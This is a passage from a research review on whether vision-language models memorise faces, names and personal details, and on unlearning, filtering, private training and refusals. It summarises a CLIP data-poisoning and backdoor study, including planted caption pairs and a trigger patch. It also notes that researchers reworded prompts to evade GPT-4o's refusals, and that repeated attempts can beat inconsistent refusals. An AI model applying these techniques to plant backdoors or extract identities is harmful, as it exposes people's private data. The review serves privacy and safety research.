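| 1 | CLIP models trained on LAION and DataComp name public figures from about a million candidates | Models retain links between faces and names for many people, though the link may come from many photographs |
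| 2 | Commercial VLMs name public figures from one photograph | Deployed models contain such links, but their training data and the stage at which they learned them are unknown |
| 3 | CLIP models recognise actors whose photographs researchers added to CC3M | A few captioned photographs can be enough in a dataset of 2.8 million pairs, and perhaps in larger ones |
| 4 | Membership tests on generative VLMs score near chance when the images are matched | Current attacks can't reliably identify a typical web image, though unusual records may behave differently |
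| 5 | GradAudit detects training pairs in curated datasets | Gradients may reveal more than outputs do, but nobody has shown this for ordinary web pictures |
| 6 | Document models state personal details that occurred once | Very little, because the models learned these details from a small question-answering dataset |
| 7 | Models guess locations in new photographs | Web pretraining teaches general knowledge, and a correct guess is no evidence of a memorised record |

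The document study provides the best evidence that a model can output a detail from a single record, but it concerns fine-tuning. That is a serious risk in itself, for example if a hospital or insurer fine-tunes a model on its own files. For web pretraining, the strongest evidence concerns people who appear many times in the data. None of these studies recovered an address or identity number that appeared only once in a VLM's web-crawled training data. A direct test would add invented identity documents to a web-scale dataset, train one model with them and another without, and then prompt both for the details.

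## Why do models retain some single records, and how do they retain harmful concepts?

A model is most likely to retain a single record when little else in the training data resembles it, or when the data contain many copies of it. A harmful concept, such as an insulting stereotype, comes from many different records, so deleting any one of them does not remove the concept from the model. The evidence on single records comes mainly from image classifiers, text-only language models and small fine-tuning experiments, so applying it to VLMs trained on billions of image-text pairs from the web involves some guesswork.

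### Rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the standard explanation of why accurate models memorise. It treats a dataset as a mixture of many small groups of similar examples, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a common group, a model can work out the label of any one example from the others. If the dataset has only one example of a group, the model can get that example right only by memorising its label, which also helps with new examples from the group.

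How much memorising a single example helps depends on how common its group is in the world, which cannot be determined from one example. Suppose a collection has 1,000 bird photographs. Among all bird photographs, 100 uncommon kinds account for 0.1% each and 10,000 very rare kinds for 0.001% each. A group with frequency α appears exactly once in a dataset of n examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. This is about 37% for an uncommon kind and 1% for a very rare one, so the collection will include about 37 uncommon kinds and 99 very rare kinds exactly once.

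Memorising the 37 uncommon birds would raise accuracy on future photographs by about 3.7 percentage points, while memorising the 99 very rare ones would add only 0.1 points. But each of the 136 appears in the training data as a single photograph of an unfamiliar bird, so a training method can't distinguish the two groups. To gain the 3.7 points, it has to memorise the very rare birds too.

Feldman expresses the average cost of failing to fit such an example as

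$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

This is the expected frequency of a group, given that exactly one example of it is in the dataset. For the 136 birds it is about 0.00028. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and failing to fit one of them lowers accuracy by at least 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on these examples is right a tenth of the time, so it loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9).

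The argument also applies to some labelling errors. If the only example of a group has a wrong label, nothing in the data contradicts it, so the model has to memorise it along with the correct ones. A model doesn't need to memorise a wrong label in a common group, because it can learn the right one from the other examples. Models often memorise those errors too, as Wang and colleagues found with mis-captioned pairs in CLIP.

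Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the pictures, because leaving out each picture in turn would have taken millions of training runs. About 1,400 models had trained on each picture and 600 had not. A picture's memorisation score was the difference between the two groups in how often they labelled it correctly.

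About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equally large random set. The difference is small because the memorised pictures included mislabelled and meaningless ones as well as rare, correct ones.

The researchers also found 1,641 cases in which one memorised training picture made a model at least 15 percentage points more likely to recognise a test picture of the same class. They involved 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set, and for 1,298 of these only one training picture had this effect. The two pictures usually looked alike. This is good evidence that memorising a rare example can be useful, though only for a small part of the test set.

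### Irrelevant details of rare examples

Feldman's theory concerns labels, but a privacy complaint is usually about other details, such as the number on a document. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) showed that in some tasks an accurate model must retain such details as well. In one task, each example is a long list of yes-or-no features. Within each group, some features are the same in every example and the rest are random. The model must identify which group a new example belongs to.

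When a group has many examples, its fixed features are easy to find because random features soon vary. The chance that a random feature has the same value in all k examples is $1/2^{k-1}$, or about one in 1,000 for 11 examples. With a single example the chance is 1, so every feature looks fixed, and the most accurate strategy is to retain nearly the whole example, including the random parts. Brown and colleagues proved that for n examples with d features each, any method close to the best possible accuracy retains an amount of information about its particular dataset proportional to nd, the size of the entire dataset. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind and recovered one-off examples just by querying the classifiers.

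In later theoretical work, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also concludes that some tasks require memorisation when only one relevant example is available, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

These results do not show that a useful VLM must retain people's passport numbers. They apply to methods with nearly optimal accuracy on simplified tasks, and a VLM may never fit a given web picture closely. The number on one passport does not help a model recognise another passport, so a developer who found the number could cover it before training without lowering the model's accuracy. But training methods cannot always separate such details from useful ones. Measures that limit all memorisation can therefore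 lower accuracy, and Feldman's analysis implies that the loss is greatest for rare groups.

### Repetition

Repetition in the training data is the most widely corroborated cause of memorisation in language models, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). The paper also notes that removing duplicates reduces memorisation and often improves the model. The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in a finished model, because a sentence that occurs often may also be easy to guess.

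Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this problem by randomising how many times they inserted each text into the training data. They trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted biographies, book passages and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. All the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

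The invented biographies gave details such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. When the smaller training set contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if given the rest of the biography, but was much less accurate if given only the name. Some kinds of detail were easier to recover than others, so a model can retain one fact from a document and not another. For three sets of test questions, a single copy was enough to raise the model's accuracy.

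The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, where sixteen copies amount to one per 31 billion tokens, compared with one per 6 billion in the smaller set. A model that received the texts only during the first quarter of training showed no memorisation of them at the end, while one that received them only during the last quarter memorised more than a model that received them throughout. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorise a text than the smaller models did.

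If VLMs behave similarly, a résumé that occurs once in an early training stage is at fairly low risk. A document in the last set of fine-tuning data is at much higher risk, and so is a portrait that appears on fifty websites, which is why the high rate of duplicates in LAION-5B is worrying. However, the Hubble models work only with text, and nobody knows how many copies of a picture have the same effect as 16 copies of a biography.

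Removing exact duplicates may not be enough. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies, and these models could still supply the details. With many versions, the larger model was better at supplying them from the name alone than one trained on identical copies. A person described in twenty differently worded captions may therefore be easier to look up than one whose caption appears twenty times unchanged.

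### A few planted pairs

For contrastive models, the closest experiment comes from security research. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested whether an attacker could make CLIP misclassify one chosen picture by adding false captions to its training data. They randomly picked a picture and a wrong class, such as "basketball", and paired the picture with several different captions that mentioned basketball. Then they trained the model from scratch on the altered dataset.

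The attacker used different captions so that training would move the picture's vector. If there were only one caption, the model could reduce its loss by moving the caption's vector towards the picture's, and the picture's own vector would hardly change. Moving the picture's vector is easier than moving the vectors of several captions.

With three planted pairs among the 3 million in CC3M, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Chance would give about 0.1%, since the model chose among 1,000 classes. With 15 planted pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Both cases have one planted pair per million, so the success rate depends on more than the proportion of planted pairs. The altered models were about as accurate on ordinary tests as unaltered ones, so such tests would not have revealed the attack.

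This experiment shows that a few pairs can change what a contrastive model has learned about one picture. A false accusation repeated under the same portrait on three websites could plausibly have a similar effect. But the models made 30 passes over the data, so with three pairs they processed the picture about 90 times. The captions were also deliberately wrong, which makes them harder to fit without memorising. An accurate caption that a model processes once or twice among billions would probably have a much weaker effect.

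### From pictures to text and back

A generative VLM can learn about somebody from pictures, text or both. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one form can recall it in the other. They invented 100 people and generated 100 training pictures and 100 written descriptions of each. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, to name each person. They trained one version only on pictures and another only on descriptions, then tested both with a new picture and a new description of each person.

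Some names carried over, but many did not. The table gives the share of people the model named correctly, with ranges covering three runs in which it also learned a three-digit "favourite number" for each person.

| Names taught from | Tested with a new picture | Tested with a new description |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100% | 62% to 68% |
| Descriptions | 35% to 36% | 100% |

Knowledge transferred more easily from pictures to text than from text to pictures. The larger 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma recalled more names in both forms, but the relation between the two stayed about the same. Adding captioned pictures of similar invented people narrowed the gap, but ordinary photographs from COCO did not.

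The transfer may be weaker for real people. Each invented person had a fixed hairstyle, set of clothes and background, which the descriptions mentioned, so "long red hair, a pink shirt and mountains" could identify someone without mentioning the face. Real people change clothes, and few captions describe a face well enough to recognise it. The names also matched each person's sex and ethnicity, so the model could rule out most of the 100.

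The favourite numbers stood in for private data, because Gemma refuses to give details such as social security numbers. When the model had learned names from pictures and numbers from names, it gave the right number for 65% of new pictures. When it had learned the names from descriptions instead, it gave the right number for only 11% of new descriptions. The setup with pictures resembles a VLM learning a person's face from photographs and their home town from text.

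The gap gives little protection, though, because a user can ask for the name first and then for the number. The model that had learned names from pictures named every new picture correctly and gave the right number for 99% of names, so this approach would nearly always succeed.

### Details irrelevant to the training task

In the experiments described so far, the models were trained to predict the planted text, label or name. Web pictures also contain details unrelated to the caption, such as a name badge in the background. A generative VLM's loss is computed only on the words it predicts, so retaining these details does not directly reduce the loss.

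Wen and colleagues tested this by printing each person's favourite number on the training pictures while still teaching the model only the names. Afterwards they printed either the right number or another person's number on a picture and compared the model's loss on the name. The score rose from about 0.5, which is chance, early in training to about 0.70 after 100 passes. The wrong numbers also came from the training data, so the model must have retained some link between a particular person and a particular number. The link was weak even after 100 passes, and the model almost never gave the right number when asked for it.

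In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem by stamping invented usernames and user IDs on pictures used for visual question answering. They fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL for a single pass over the data. They argue that a model might retain the stamps because it trains on small batches. If two of the four pictures in a batch have the stamp "Carlos Diaz" and both have the answer "yes", the name briefly appears useful for predicting the answer. The coincidence disappears over the whole dataset, but the model has already adjusted its parameters to it.

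To look for traces, the researchers stamped new pictures with usernames, half from the training set and half from a second set. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart from the model's internal vectors. For Qwen-VL on one of the datasets, the results were:

| Question put to the model | Before fine-tuning | Stamps on 50% of pictures | Stamps on all pictures |
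|---|---|---|---|
| What is the username? | 85.5% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| What is the user ID? | 82.0% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

The probe was right more than 90% of the time on the fine-tuned models, but it was already right 85.5% of the time on a model that had never trained on the stamps. Each set had only five usernames, all visible in the test pictures, so the probe could learn which names belonged to which set. Fine-tuning added 6 to 9 percentage points, but this gain might come from the model getting better at reading stamps in general. Fine-tuning on a third set of names would have tested this.

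Ju and colleagues also conclude that the model had linked the usernames to their IDs, because the probe did well when the question was about the ID. But the probe could have done well without such a link, since the username was still visible in the picture and the probe had to identify only the set, not the ID. When the researchers asked the model for the ID directly, it never gave the right one.

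The retained signal was therefore weak, even though the conditions favoured retention. With stamps on half the pictures, each username appeared on about a tenth of the fine-tuning data, whereas a name badge in one web photograph appears once. These two studies show that a model can retain irrelevant details to some extent, but give no evidence that anyone could extract such a detail from a web-trained VLM.

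### Associations in the data and in the model

Models learn stereotypes from many records rather than from any single one. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) traced some stereotypes from the training data to the finished models. They used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million human figures in 108 million LAION-400M pictures. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related and negative content more often than expected.

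The researchers then measured how often each gender appeared with various categories in the captions, and compared this with how strongly models trained on the dataset associated that gender with those categories. A straight-line fit predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. For example, if women appear in 80% of the pictures for one category and 30% for another, the fit predicts that the model will associate the first more strongly with women, in proportion to the difference.

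This is strong evidence that much of the bias comes from the data, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not change the captions and retrain the models. The remaining 30% to 40% could come from indirect associations, the training method or errors in the labels. The ethnicity labels are less reliable than the gender labels. Two human annotators' agreement on ethnicity was only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the software agreed with them about as well.

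Girrbach and colleagues also summarise earlier audits. In one from 2024, Birhane and co-authors found that training on the larger LAION dataset of 2 billion pairs could amplify stereotypes, such as classifying Black and Latino men as criminals. In another from the same year, Díaz and co-authors examined the captions and pictures in LAION-400M, rather than a trained model, and found that terms for queer identities occurred with sexualised content.

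Enlarging a dataset dilutes a single record more than it dilutes a stereotype. If a collection grows from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs, one family photograph's share of the data falls to a fifth of what it was. If the new pages contain an insulting association as often as the old ones did, its share stays the same, and the model trains on five times as many examples of it.

The 60% to 70% figure applies to gender associations in CLIP and an image generator, not to slurs or sexualised stereotypes. A generative VLM with a CLIP encoder may inherit these gender associations, but its language model has also learned from separate text, so the figure can't be applied to newer VLMs.

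### Why leaving out one picture changes almost nothing

The usual memorisation score measures the effect of leaving out one example, so it is unsuitable for detecting a concept. Suppose that, of 1,000 captions describing members of some group, 400 use an insulting word, 250 use the most common neutral word, and the rest use various others. A model that learns only these proportions would, when shown a picture of someone from the group, give the insult a probability of 0.4, making it the most likely answer.

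Removing one of the 400 insulting pairs and retraining the model lowers the probability to 399/999, or 0.3994. Each of the 400 pairs therefore has a memorisation score of 0.0006. A test for memorised pairs would find none, although the model's most likely answer is an insult.

| Insulting pairs removed | Probability of the insult | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | Insult |
| 1 | 0.399 | Insult |
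| 100 | 0.333 | Insult |
| 151 | 0.293 | Neutral word |
| 400 | 0 | Neutral word |

Summing the individual scores still underestimates the pairs' combined effect. The 400 scores sum to 0.24, but removing all 400 pairs lowers the probability by 0.40. Removing a single pair has little effect because the model learns the same thing from the remaining pairs.

The same effect occurs in real models, although they learn much more than proportions. Carlini and Terzis planted an association by adding a small checkerboard patch to 300 different pictures in CC3M and giving them all captions about one class. The trained model assigned new pictures with the patch to that class about half the time. Pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. Removing one of the 300 would presumably have made little difference, since the other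 299 have the same patch and the same kind of caption.

### Attribution decay in image generators

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured this effect in diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. These are image generators, not VLMs. The two MIT researchers asked how much a generated image would change if one unit of the training data had never been there. A unit could be a single picture, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. Their measure, the counterfactual radius, is the largest change that removing any one unit can cause:

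$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i\, d(y, y'_i)$$

Here y is the generated image, $y'_i$ is the image generated without unit i from the same random noise, and d is the distance between the two. A small radius means no single unit had much influence on the image.

Retraining a model for every unit would have taken too much compute, so the study trained several small diffusion models, each on part of the data, and averaged their predictions. With four models and six pictures, each picture can go to a different pair of models. Discarding the two models trained on the first picture removes its influence. Every other picture was used to train at least one of the remaining two models, because no two pictures share the same pair. With 20 models and each picture going to ten of them, there are 184,756 possible assignments, enough for the largest dataset in the study.

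Dai and Gifford trained 24 such ensembles on 256 to 162,770 pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, faces, artworks and other subjects. The average radius fell as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay. On logarithmic scales, dataset size accounted for 85% of the variation in radius when they compared pixels and 59% when they compared content using CLIP vectors. The radius also fell when a unit was a whole person or artist.

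In one example, the nearest match to a generated picture in a set of 50,000 artworks was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When the researchers removed all of Jones's works, the generated picture hardly changed. In a set of only 1,336 artworks, removing the works of the nearest match's artist changed the result considerably.

Two checks make the result more convincing. Dai and Gifford retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits and found the same decline, so the ensembles did not cause it. They also divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time from training sets of different sizes. The radius still fell as the training sets grew, although the share removed stayed the same. They suggest that larger datasets repeat the same features many times, so other pictures make up for the missing ones. If so, the effect should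 also occur in other kinds of model, including VLMs, but they did not test any of these.

The paper's conclusion that attribution is "practically impossible" for today's diffusion models goes beyond its experiments. The largest training set had 162,770 pictures, while commercial generators train on up to about a billion. The results also describe typical outputs, and Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even very large generators produce near-copies of training pictures at a rate of around one in a million. Such a copy may well depend on a single source. Generated faces were usually independent of any one person in the data, but this may not hold when a user asks for a person by name.

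Removing a larger group can have a clear effect. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), an earlier study with similar ensembles, removing a whole class of pictures weakened the model's ability to generate that class. *GUDA* proposes a way to estimate the influence of a group, such as an artistic style, that takes less computation. It briefly trains the finished model further instead of retraining it from scratch.

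Removing an artist's own works from the training data may not be enough to stop a model from producing similar images. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai what would happen if a developer removed everything by David Hockney. Dai called the case speculative, but said a model could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained in the data, such as parodies, imitations or photographs with the painting in the background. The experiments do not test this directly, because they removed artists and looked at how generated pictures changed, without asking the model for a named artist's style.

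### Removing a record and removing a concept

Removing a record and removing a concept are therefore different tasks. A developer can remove a family photograph by finding it and its copies, but to remove an insulting stereotype, they would have to find thousands of captions, including sarcastic ones and ones that a keyword search would miss. Deleting the captions they find may only weaken the association. In the example with 400 insults, the insult remained the most likely answer after 100 deletions.

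Removing a stereotype also has a different goal from removing a photograph. A model without the stereotype should still recognise people from the group and describe them normally, and should perhaps still recognise the insult so that it can moderate content. A list of training examples does not specify which behaviour should change, so the developer has to decide this and test the change with new pictures. A test for a removed photograph needs the photograph itself or details from it.

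Success in removing a harmful concept from a model is weak evidence that the model has forgotten single records, and vice versa. For example, a model that no longer insults a group may still name one of its members from a photograph. Requests to remove a public figure, a copyrighted character or an artist's style fall between the two tasks, because each is specific enough to name but is learned from many pictures.

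## Could filtering, retraining or refusals make unlearning unnecessary?

Filtering, retraining or refusals could make unlearning unnecessary in many cases. A developer who filters the training data well has less to remove later, one with a small model can retrain it, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can block many unwanted answers within hours. Unlearning is hardest to replace when the model is already trained, retraining costs too much, and blocking answers would not solve the problem, for example because the developer is about to publish the parameters.

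### Filtering and deduplication

A model can't memorise a record it never trained on, so filtering is the most dependable protection for the records it catches. It works however cleverly someone queries the model, and still works after the developer publishes the parameters. Deleting duplicates reduces the risk from records the filter misses, as the Hubble experiments with repeated biographies suggest.

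Large developers already filter their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using filters to reduce personal information and classifiers to keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. However, even accurate filters miss many items in a collection of billions.

A filter also runs before training, so it can only target what the developer knows about and considers unwanted at the time. After training, a woman may withdraw her consent for a newspaper to publish her photograph, a court may find that a caption was false, or a child-protection organisation may add a picture to its list of known abuse images. Updating the filter will then improve the next model but leave the current one unchanged.

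Filtering is also less effective against things that appear in many pictures. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The model could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

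### Differentially private training

Text masking and similar changes reduce memorisation on average without guaranteeing anything about a particular record, whereas differentially private training provides a guarantee for each record. This guarantee uses the same inequality, with ε and δ, that can define approximate unlearning, but it compares models trained with a given image-text pair to models trained without it. Apart from the small allowance δ, no set of possible models can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely in one case as in the other, so the pair's influence is limited from the start. Bogen and colleagues note that some people therefore consider removal unnecessary for models trained this way.

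The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain photograph was in the training data, and δ is small enough to ignore. If ε is 1, examining the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most e/(1 + e), or 73%. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. In practice, the protection seems to be much better than this worst case. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models with ε as high as 100 can resist known attacks. This evidence is experimental, so a stronger attack could overturn it.

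During training, the usual method computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, sums the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to C. If C is 1, an ordinary example's gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, while an unusual example's gradient of length 20 shrinks to 1. The unusual example then has twice the influence of the ordinary one instead of forty times. The noise helps to hide the remaining influence. This method probably reduces accuracy most on rare examples, as Feldman's analysis of the long tail predicts.

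The method doesn't directly suit contrastive models. CLIP's loss for one image depends on all the other captions in the batch, so it can't be split into a separate term for each pair. *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (2023) presented an early private version of CLIP. Sander and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model to write captions instead, because the captioning loss for each pair depends only on that pair.

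They trained this model, DP-Cap, on 233 million pairs from LAION-2B with ε set to 8. A simple classifier using its image vectors classified 65.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, up from 56.5% for the best earlier private model. Two changes to training helped most. The model first learned basic visual features from computer-generated textures, which contain no private data. The researchers also used batches of 1.3 million pairs, about 40 times as large as CLIP's, to spread the same noise over more examples.

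The loss of accuracy from private training is hard to put in one number. For classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet alone, Sander and colleagues cite 39.2% accuracy with ε at 8 and at least 88% without privacy. DP-Cap did far better than 39.2%, but it trained on many more pictures, and its final classifier was not private. On a test of understanding relations between objects in pictures, it came close to an ordinary captioning model and beat an ordinary CLIP model. Two years later, *Bodhi VLM* (2026), a paper presenting a method for auditing privacy noise in VLMs, still cited 65.8% as the better of two results for private training on LAION data.

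The guarantee also covers only one pair, even if a person appears in many. With k copies of a picture, the effective ε is k times as large, so a portrait on fifty websites has an ε of 400 instead of 8, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless. The training data therefore needs to be deduplicated as well. Private training gives no protection against stereotypes, because it is designed to preserve what many examples have in common.

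A hospital or insurer with a small private collection can use it without training a model on it. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) describes a method that combines hundreds of private examples into a compact set of vectors, adds noise once, and uses the result to steer a model without changing its parameters. With ε at 1, the model scored 50% on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. It scored 55% without the privacy protection and 35% without any examples, so the private version kept three quarters of the gain from the examples. If a patient withdrew consent, the hospital could discard the vectors and compute new ones without that patient's data.

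### Retraining

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted records is exact unlearning by definition, and it is usually the best option for a small model. For example, a company that fine-tuned a model overnight on its own files can delete a file and repeat the fine-tuning the next night.

Radford and colleagues reported that a larger model, the biggest vision-transformer version of the original CLIP, took 12 days to train on 256 V100 processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours. Retraining separately for each of 100 requests would keep those processors busy for more than three years. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could handle requests in batches instead. Monthly retraining would take 144 days of computing a year, but somebody who asked just after a run had started would wait about six weeks for the next one to finish.

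How much training a developer must repeat to remove a document from a generative VLM depends on when the document entered training. Qwen3-VL's four stages used about 2.2 trillion tokens, of which the last stage used 100 billion. If the document occurred only in that stage and the developer had saved the model just before it, they would have to repeat less than 5% of the work. If the document was also in the text used to train the underlying language model, they would have to start there. In Morris and colleagues' example, that training alone used about seven times as many tokens as all four Qwen stages together. Saving intermediate versions and introducing the most sensitive data last would therefore greatly reduce the retraining needed to remove that data later. However, this order could also increase memorisation of the sensitive data, because the Hubble models memorised more of the texts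 they received late in training.

Retraining also depends on a complete list of the records to leave out. If the list misses some pictures of a person, even exact retraining still leaves that person in the model. Bogen and colleagues ask what the list should contain when someone wants their pictures removed: only portraits of that person, also family photographs that show other people, or even pictures in which the person is in the background. Finding all of these in a web-sized collection would require face recognition, which makes mistakes and raises its own privacy problems.

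### Training in shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. The system then combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. The models exchange no information during training, so each record can influence only one of them, and removing the record means retraining only that model. The method also divides each shard into slices and saves the model before adding each slice. Removing a record from the last slice then requires repeating only the last step of that shard's training.

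With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining one model, or 5% of the system. Further requests may fall in the same shard or in others. The probability that a given shard escapes all of n random requests is $0.95^n$, so the expected share to retrain is $1 - 0.95^n$:

| Requests handled together | Expected share of the system to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
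| 100 | 99% |

Twenty requests therefore affect about 13 of the 20 models, and a hundred affect nearly all of them. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this among SISA's limitations. Copies cause the same problem. If one person's portrait appears fifty times and the copies are scattered at random, a single request affects 92% of the models. Putting all the copies in one shard would solve this, but the developer would have to find them before training, and could then delete most of them anyway.

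Sharding can also lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), it works well for simple tasks, but harder ones also need other methods, such as starting every model from the same pretrained one. The data used for pretraining isn't sharded. If the pretrained model learned somebody's face from web pictures, all 20 models inherit what it learned, and retraining one shard doesn't remove it.

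Sharding also handles rare subjects poorly. If the data contain one photograph of an unusual bird, only one of the 20 models has trained on it, and the other 19 can outvote that model. A developer of a generative VLM would also have to run 20 models for every answer. Finally, the developer has to choose sharding before training starts. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add it to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B.

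### Refusals and output filters

Refusals take little time and few resources to add, and they can cover material that unlearning can't. A rule against naming strangers applies to every face, regardless of which training images the model learned it from. It also applies when the model gets a name from a badge or caption in the user's own photograph, so there is no training record to remove.

Providers differ in whether their models will identify people in images. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to image input, Claude cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-4V, its 2023 image model, that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash readily named public figures in 2025. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the new models perform about as well as earlier ones on tests with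 disallowed combinations of text and image. Those tests cover unsafe answers in general, so they do not measure how often the models identify people.

A model can refuse most ordinary questions and still answer a determined user. Webster and Furon, for example, got the names of many public figures from GPT-4o by wording their prompts to avoid its refusals. Refusals can also vary between identical requests. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to alter pictures of people according to sensitive attributes, such as sexual orientation. Gemini refused much less often than GPT but was consistent, while GPT sometimes refused and sometimes carried out the same request. If a model is inconsistent, a user who is refused can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

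Irrelevant details can also change how often a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested open VLMs on 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, first as text alone and then with a blank picture attached. The table shows the share refused by three of the models:

| Model | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image |
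|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |

Attaching a blank picture, which adds no information, made these models refuse more requests of every kind. A developer who measured refusals only with pictures attached would therefore overestimate how often the model would refuse the same requests as plain text. The tests used general requests rather than requests to name people, so the exact rates may not apply to requests to identify faces.

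Another approach is to alter the picture instead of the model. *PrivMark* (2026) makes small changes to an image's pixels that steer a VLM away from disclosing private details. Its description mode lowered LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on a test of general questions about pictures from 62.3% to 47.6%. The mode that steers the model towards refusing lowered it only to 58.1%, but reduced accuracy more on two other models.

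A company can also put filters around a model. OpenAI describes classifiers that monitor the internal activity of its larger GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It also describes scanning some conversations. A company can improve such filters without changing the model. But a filter has to detect what it blocks, so to stop a model from giving out a woman's passport number, the company may have to keep the number, or a fingerprint of it, in the filter. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem at Facebook, which once asked users to upload their own intimate pictures so that it could find and remove copies on its platform.

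Filters also leave the model able to produce the material. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has a separate category for unsafe images that the moderation system blocked before the user saw them. Counting refusals doesn't show how much a model has retained. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of privacy questions for VLMs, counts any attempt at an answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong, so its refusal scores measure how willing a model is to answer.

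### Telling a model to forget

The easiest form of suppression is an instruction in the prompt. *Can VLMs Truly Forget?* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLM-UnBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model told to forget a visual concept still recognises it. The concepts include objects, scenes, colours, brand logos and celebrities. The 13 open VLMs tested were each shown a picture with four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

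For the celebrity questions, they picked five of 17 famous people as the ones to forget and used 30 pictures of each. They first asked who was in the picture without any special instruction. Then they listed the five names, told the model not to identify or reveal them, and told it to choose a different option if the right answer was on the list. In a third test, they gave the model the right answer and told it to avoid it. The table shows how often five of the models still chose the right name:

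| Model | No instruction | Told not to reveal the five names | Given the answer and told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 95.3% | 94.7% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion parameters | 96.0% | 92.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 70.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 90.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.7% |

The realistic instruction in the second column had little effect on most models. Qwen3-VL-2B did better with it, perhaps because the list of names worked as a hint. Results for everyday objects were similar, and most models still recognised nearly all of them.
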